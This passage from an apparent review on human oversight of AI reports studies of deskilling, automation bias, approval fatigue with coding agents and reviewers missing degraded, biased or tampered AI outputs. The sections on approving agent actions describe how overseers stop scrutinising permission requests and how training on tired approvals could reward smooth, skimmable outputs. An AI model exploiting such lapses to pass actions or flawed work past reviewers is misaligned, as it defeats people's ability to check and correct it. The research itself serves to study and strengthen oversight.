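Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of its earlier level. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

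The row for procedures with AI is harder to explain. In a randomised trial the same device had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, yet here doctors using it found adenomas less often than before it arrived. Their own searching may have deteriorated so much that the software made up only part of the loss, or something else may have lowered detection in every procedure. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients from the waiting list, so the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could account for some of the fall. Detection also fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

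Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. The same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. A loss of focus or motivation, which the researchers suggest, fits the short period better. The doctors also kept practising, as they did nearly half of the later procedures without AI. The study is therefore a weak test of Bainbridge's claim about skills that people no longer use.

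In a letter of the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors had reallocated their skills, putting less effort into spotting polyps and more into exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they found. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In a published reply, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

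Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no decline in a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which followed one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined with AI. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates showed no significant change. This study also has weaknesses. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors also found more invasive cancers in the group without AI (31 against 16), which the team's *Reply to Henry and East* attributes mainly to unmeasured differences between the groups. Together, the two studies don't settle whether using AI leads to skill loss in colonoscopy.

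### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask its user to approve each one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this arrangement reproduces Bainbridge's ironies. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging each step, remembering the plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent also produces material faster than anyone can read it. After many requests, users stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

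*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the rate does not prove inattention. The announcement also describes a more informative test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

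Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue cannot explain why testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have expected no danger, or may have cared less because the code was not theirs. Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these approvals, which gave it an interest in showing that people perform badly.

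Reading a request carefully takes time and rarely prevents harm, which encourages users to click through. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful reading takes 20 seconds and catches half of the dangerous ones. On average, each reading then prevents 1/2,000 of the harm from a dangerous request, so it is worth the time only if that harm is equivalent to losing more than 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, of work. A user whose agent can delete a customer database therefore has good reason to read carefully, while one who could lose only an afternoon's work has little, though both may see similar requests.

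People do push back when they often find something to object to. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent submits for approval. Plans may be easier to disagree with than commands, but finding something to change in two plans out of five also gives users a regular reason to keep reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may be shifting their attention from single steps to the overall course of the work, although we can't tell from the number of interruptions whether they stop the right actions.

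Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show whether the work does the overseer lasting harm. Their paper contains no new experiment, and a decline within one session may disappear after a night's sleep.

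They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' approval, and a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly. Training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next user's review even more superficial. Researchers could test for this by tracking whether an agent's explanations become easier to skim as its users grow tired.

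## Why people follow wrong advice when contrary evidence is in view

Some reviewers look at evidence that an output is wrong and approve it anyway, which Jovchevski and colleagues call "strong" automation bias. For example, a radiologist may study a whole mammogram, think a patch looks harmless, and still record the software's suggested rating of "suspicious".

At least four processes could produce this behaviour, and each calls for a different test.

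| Process | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A person starts from the suggested answer and adjusts it too little | Attribute the suggestion to different sources and see whether the pull remains |
| Fitting the evidence | A person interprets ambiguous details so that they agree with the suggestion | Ask what the person sees as well as what they conclude |
| Authority | A person assumes that the machine knows better | Keep the suggestion the same and change only its label |
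| Fluency | A person takes smooth, confident wording as a sign of truth | Keep the answer and its source the same and change only the wording |

Most experiments let several of these operate at once. An experiment on grading comes closest to isolating authority.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers marked a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed them which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. The others saw one with a single correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5, then measured how far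 each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

When the 5 was harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The paper's main figure, a 22% larger gap under the AI label, is based on a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the 5 was lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

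A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would have been 3 points below the correct mark of 8. On average, teachers corrected only about half of that error, whether they thought an AI or a colleague had made it. When the mark was attributed to a colleague, 1.38 points of error remained, which deference to AI cannot explain. Anchoring on the 5 probably explains much of it, though some teachers may have believed that the work deserved less than an 8. The AI label had a smaller additional effect.

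The 95% confidence interval for lenient marks runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a combined analysis, however, the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou suggests that people read an AI's strictness as competence. The study offers only mixed support for this. Teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted statistically for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, but they gave those ratings after choosing their own mark. On average they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when it was harsh, so it is hard to see how respect for its ability made them defer to it.

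The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or rated their technological skills highly. It had little or no detectable effect among the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap.

### What experience protects against

The teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. Radiologists have to interpret shadows on an image, so the evidence they can weigh against a suggestion is less certain.

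In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories generally mean a greater suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group. The last column of the table applies the earlier accuracy formula to a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, as this one was in the second set.

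| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The system alone would have scored 70%, so only the most experienced group did better than the AI, and only just.

All three groups did about equally well when the AI was right. The most experienced radiologists were therefore better at telling its wrong suggestions from its right ones, rather than simply more sceptical of it. But even they, with more than 15 years of experience on average, gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

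Experience helped most clearly against false alarms. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that the inexperienced group was less confident in its own ratings. That lower confidence would give them more reason to accept the AI's suggestion.

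The experiment compared correct AI suggestions with incorrect ones, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms unaided. Because the rating scale has several categories, a radiologist could also give a wrong rating that differed from the AI's. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not to a product in use.

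*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study, had nine readers check the same brain scans with and without AI for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Some of the AI's false alarms marked harmless variations in the blood vessels that can resemble an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 when the AI flagged them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The scans weren't simply too hard for the inexperienced readers, who did as well as the very experienced ones without AI. The results support the idea that experience protects against false alarms, but nine readers are too few to establish that long experience makes anyone immune.

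The aneurysm ratings don't show whether readers came to see a bulge or saw a normal vessel but trusted the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed their minds after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, some said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and a similar number said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A second opinion should prompt people to look again, but growing more confident because an AI's output matches their own rating adds little unless the AI is known to be good. People can't always say why they changed their minds, though, so self-reports only partly separate the two explanations.

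### Cognitive surrender

A person can ask a chatbot for an answer before forming a view of their own. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keep reasoning about the result.

The experiments used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer often comes to mind first. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone who doubts an answer can check it in seconds with information already on the screen.

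In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

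| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves, and those working alone already got more than half of the puzzles wrong. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 percentage points. Participants consulted the faulty chatbot on only 52.8% of these puzzles, so if its presence made no difference when they did not consult it, consulting it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points (14.3/0.528). On this rough estimate, about a third of the wrong answers that people took from the chatbot replaced a right answer of their own, and the rest were on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway.

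Wrong advice also matters when it confirms a mistake people would have made alone. Participants with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People whose mistakes it confirmed became surer of themselves, and so were probably less likely to look for the error later.

Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it on 73.2% of puzzles, overrode it and answered correctly on 19.7%, and overrode it but still answered wrongly on 7.1%. Shaw and Nave count every case of following the chatbot as surrender, but they infer this from the answer alone. Someone could work through the chatbot's justification carefully and still reach the same wrong answer.

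People were more likely to correct the chatbot if they scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or "need for cognition" (a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). Each standard deviation of extra trust in AI was associated with more than four times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The experimenters did not control any of these traits. People with high fluid intelligence may also resist wrong answers simply because they can solve the puzzles.

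In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit barely changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit), though it lowered their overall accuracy. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

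This experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. The money could have made people think harder, and the feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was unreliable. Participants who received both also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot (64.2% correct, compared with 42.4%), which suggests that greater effort explains at least part of the improvement. They still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

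### Fluent arguments

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each and answered each again. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had a record of arguing for right answers, wrong answers or a mixture.

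When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Evidently, people could not tell from the conversations alone which chatbot to trust. But the questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right with two options to choose from, so participants often lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad argument. They might have done better on a subject they knew well.

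These participants had recorded their own answers before seeing the chatbot's, a procedure some designers recommend as a remedy for automation bias. Anchoring on the chatbot's answer is therefore unlikely to explain why they changed their minds.

Authority explains only part of the effect. In one of the experiments, some participants had a conversation with the chatbot while others saw only a line stating its answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive, although both groups had reason to think the advice came from an AI. Besides wording its advice fluently, the chatbot could use a conversation to give reasons, answer objections and flatter the participant. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

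Chatbots with a helpful or mixed record also persuaded participants more often than human advisers did (83% versus 65%). The human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less skilfully, so the difference may not mean that people give a statement more weight because it comes from a machine.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made diagnoses with AI advice. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Evidently the students could not reliably use the explanations to tell good advice from bad.

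None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluency, because the arguments and explanations added content as well as polish. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that assured language strengthens automation bias among clinicians, but found no study that tested this directly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice made people less willing to answer "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. It leaves three explanations open. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit to an answer once one is available, or fluent text may suppress the uncertainty that would normally make them pause. An experimenter could test the third explanation by presenting the same wrong answer in halting and in polished prose.

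### Attitudes to AI

If authority matters, people who think well of AI should be more likely to follow its wrong advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with guidance, half of which was wrong. The guidance supposedly came from an AI for some participants and from humans for others.

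Participants agreed with the AI on an average of 48.4 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, they agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues infer that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

A simpler explanation is that the guidance may have made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. In an earlier study without guidance, people were right about 67% of the time. At that rate, someone who ignored the guidance would agree with it on 26.8 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13.2 of the 40 where it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have added about 3.5 agreements when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong. These similar increases seem to fit this explanation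 better than strategic use, and they would explain why overall accuracy, at 66%, was no better than in the earlier study.

Among people with AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, while trust in other people had no such association among those with human guidance. The result came from the questionnaire items on negative views, such as finding AI sinister. Agreement with positive statements about AI did not predict performance. A lack of wariness, rather than enthusiasm, may therefore have hurt performance. The study measured attitudes after the task and did not try to change them, so it can't show that making people warier would improve their judgment.

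Participants' accounts of how they used the guidance did not match their behaviour well. Those who said they always used it agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. An institution may therefore learn little from asking its reviewers how much they rely on a system.

### When people reject good advice

People also reject good advice from machines. Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, and Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) on "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's in structured tasks. The two findings are compatible, because someone may begin with high expectations of a machine and lose faith after an error they would have forgiven in a colleague. Jones and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which participants relied heavily on chatbots at first and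 cut back only when they received evidence of mistakes.

Experts may give an AI too little weight even without such a disappointment. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although two readings of the same image share much of their evidence.

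A person can give an AI too little weight on average and still be misled by its mistakes, so this finding is compatible with the mammography experiment. Suppose a radiologist thinks that a patient has a 20% chance of disease, the AI puts it at 90%, and the AI's record would justify a combined estimate of 80%. A radiologist who moves to 50% has given the AI too little weight. But if the AI is wrong and the patient is healthy, the same move makes the radiologist's estimate worse. Someone who looks only at the AI's errors could therefore conclude that the radiologist relies on it too much, even if the radiologist relies on it too little across all patients.

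In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar mixture among people checking facts online. They responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers distinguished this overconfidence from "AI neglect", in which people act as if the AI were less accurate than it is. Evidence of the AI's accuracy would address neglect but might do little for people who overrate their own judgment.

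Prior beliefs can also determine which advice people accept. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), call this selective adherence. Their experiments in the Netherlands found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. In one, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. Civil servants did not show this pattern in a later experiment, run soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence may depend on what reviewers have recently learned to worry about. It would do most harm where a system has learned the reviewer's prejudices from past decisions, because the reviewer would approve its biased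 outputs and object mainly to the others.

### When to expect deference or rejection

A simple model helps to predict which way a reviewer will err. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the reviewer and the system disagree, and that the reviewer treats the two judgments as independent. Let p be how sure the reviewer is of their own answer, and r̂, as before, the reliability they believe the system to have. Following the system looks better if

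r̂·(1−p) > p·(1−r̂)

which simplifies to r̂ > p.

A radiologist who is 80% sure that a patch is harmless, but sees it flagged as harmful by software they believe is 90% reliable, should conclude that their own reading has only about a 31% chance of being right. Deferring to the software is then reasonable, even though most of the visible evidence points the other way. But if a fault has cut the software's true reliability to 50% without the radiologist knowing, their reading still has an 80% chance of being right, and deferring is a serious mistake.

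People are likely to defer to a system when a run of correct outputs has raised their estimate of its reliability, no feedback has lowered that estimate, and inexperience or ambiguous evidence keeps them unsure of their own judgment. They are likely to reject its advice when they have just seen it fail or when they overrate their own judgment. A chatbot's persuasive argument can make people less confident in their judgment without adding any real evidence, and people do not resist a suggestion that matches what they already believe.

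The model does not explain the Greek teachers' behaviour well. Their list of correct and incorrect answers should have made them almost certain of the fair mark, yet they left nearly half of the harsh error uncorrected, even when they thought a colleague had made it. Anchoring may not require a reviewer to believe that the system is right, since a suggested number can influence the answer even when the reviewer has good reason to ignore it.

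## What reviewers catch when outputs are degraded, biased or tampered with

A reviewer has good reasons to defer to a reliable system, but those reasons no longer hold if the system breaks, begins to be used on patients it handles badly, or is tampered with. Researchers have deliberately corrupted a system's output to study what people notice in these situations.

### A system that fails in stages

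The heart-sound trial mentioned earlier simulated a malfunction during use. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors practising under supervision, and only 11 were experienced.

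Participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it got worse with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others gave their own answer first and could then revise it, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Their first answers also show how well people did unaided.

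| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5%, below the AI's |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 58.3%, above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |

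Unaided accuracy did not change significantly across the blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline. Participants corrected some of the AI's errors but also abandoned correct answers. They would have done better by copying the AI in the first block and ignoring it in the other three.

The AI was wrong ten times in a row at the end of the experiment. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

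In the last block, people who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's were 52.1% accurate, close to chance, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because the AI was wrong every time, the people who answered first and then switched to its answer were giving up correct judgments they had already recorded. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points for the gap between the groups, so the trial provides only weak evidence that answering first made people less accurate, and no sign that it protected them.

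Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers fell although their accuracy did not. This drop was detectable by the third block, while the drop in trust in the AI was detectable only by the fourth. The difference in timing is weak evidence that self-doubt came first, because participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only twice per block, and their trust ratings varied more. Over the whole experiment, confidence in final answers fell by about 0.35 points and trust in the AI by about 0.37, both on five-point scales. Even after ten wrong answers in a row, the average trust rating was neutral, at 3.03.

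Self-doubt was a fairly natural response to what participants could see. Someone who was right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes were independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on about 26% of recordings in the first block, 44% in the second, 50% in the third and 80% in the fourth. Growing disagreement suggests that either the person or the AI has got worse, but it doesn't show which. Someone who believed the AI was 96% accurate and was only 80% sure of their own answers would have reason to defer every time.

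By the fourth block, though, the disagreements clearly indicated a problem with the AI. Even a person guessing at random would disagree with a 96% accurate AI only about half the time, so disagreement on eight recordings out of ten is hard to explain by the listener's errors. People judging one recording at a time probably don't count their disagreements, but software that stored both sets of answers could count them and raise an alarm without knowing any of the correct diagnoses.

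The trial has clear limits. Reliability only fell, and in the same order for everyone. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched sound and pictures, so the researchers can't tell which of the two affected people more. Participants had no patient to examine and no medical history beyond a few basic details. A real malfunction might be subtler, and doctors in a busy clinic would have less time to think about it. Experience made no detectable difference, but with 11 experienced doctors, the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

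Whether reviewers catch a fault also depends on how visible it is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect in its code. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks, some never produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. More effort might have helped those who checked too little, but those who misread the evidence needed to understand it better.

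### Biased advice about patients

A malfunction that affects every case raises the overall error rate, but a biased model can be accurate for most people while repeatedly erring in the same direction for one group.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They made some diagnoses alone, some with an ordinary AI model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia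 for any patient aged 80 or over.

| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations were heatmaps showing which part of the X-ray had influenced the model. Some made the fault visible, for instance by showing that the model had relied on low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. Clinicians who saw the heatmaps lost slightly less accuracy, but the 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). To spot the fault from a heatmap, a clinician has to know what the heatmap represents and recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant.

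Each clinician saw only three cases with biased predictions, too few to notice a rule about age. But they could still judge each patient on the evidence, as they had done reasonably well without AI. The biased advice lowered their accuracy about four times as much as the ordinary advice raised it. At those rates, a model without explanations would reduce overall accuracy if it was biased for more than about one patient in five (2.9/14.2).

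### Evidence that the reviewer helps to create

Feedback on outcomes might help reviewers correct for a model's bias that they couldn't detect from a single case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed each doctor 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the treatment and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

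The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 different doctors, the treatment was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the true value as the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

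| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The doctors' choices made the labels look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.893 × 0.7 + 0.107 × 0.2 ≈ 65%), compared with about 14 of those labelled as having low sensitivity (0.557 × 0.7 + 0.443 × 0.2 ≈ 48%). A doctor who compared the two groups would see the gap the AI had predicted, but only because one group had received more treatment. The doctor should have compared only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

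In the second experiment, overall recovery was the same in both groups, but the doctors saw treatment followed by recovery about 16 times among the "highly sensitive" patients and 8 times among the others. People tend to overrate a treatment they often see followed by recovery, and to pay too little attention to patients who recover without it. Treating nearly everyone makes this worse, because it leaves few untreated patients for comparison. But a lack of untreated patients can't be the whole explanation. About 19 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity went untreated and 70% of them recovered, yet doctors gave the useless treatment an average rating of 47.2 for that group.

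Some doctors may have understood "effectiveness" as the share of treated patients who recovered. That share was 70% in both experiments, close to the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. But it was also 70% for the other patients, for whom the doctors rated effectiveness about 20 points lower, so this interpretation explains the high ratings but not the difference between the groups.

In the experiment where the treatment worked, the mistake of following the labels would deny it to patients who would have benefited. In the other experiment, it would give patients a useless treatment, possibly in place of one that would have helped.

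Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the invented disease, and in ordinary practice they learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their early decisions, but it is less convincing for ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments had no group with labels from another source, so they don't show that people trust an AI's label more than anyone else's. An earlier version with members of the public found the same pattern without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI. In the first experiment, doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how strongly they followed the labels.

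### Keeping a bias after the AI has gone

If biased advice changes how people judge, removing the system may not remove the bias. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute asked students and online volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images made of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for every kind of image except one, in which 40% of the cells were one colour and 60% the other, and it got those images wrong every time.

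In the first experiment, people with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images it got wrong, compared with 0.7 for people without it. The next two experiments added a phase without the AI.

| | Error rate with the AI | Error rate later, without the AI | Error rate of people who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% |

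People also carried the AI's bias over to images it had never classified. Some of these images had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither classification was correct under the rule. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified on average 2.9 of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for those who had not. In the third experiment, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

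Participants who had shown they could do the task well still made more errors once they had the AI. In the third experiment, one group started without the AI and made errors on only 7% of the critical images. After the AI was introduced, their error rate rose to 37%.

Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not help either. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of participants said so. Someone can know that a system is fallible and still not recognise which of its outputs are wrong. Participants may also have adopted the AI's wrong rule for the difficult images while rejecting other advice.

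Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors may have persisted because people had learned a new rule from the AI or because they needed time to start looking carefully again. The spread of errors to new images fits the first explanation better. The unaided phase came straight after the assisted one and had at most 40 images, so the experiments can't show whether the bias would last for weeks. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reports that a warning reduces the effect.

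Inherited bias could undermine the common safeguard of having staff check an AI independently. A hospital may ask staff for their own judgment before showing them the AI's, or have them audit a sample of its decisions. But staff who have used the system for months may repeat its mistakes, and the hospital would then take their agreement as confirmation that the AI was right.

### When overseers know that the AI discriminates

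The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers who already knew about a bias would correct it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

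Some professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

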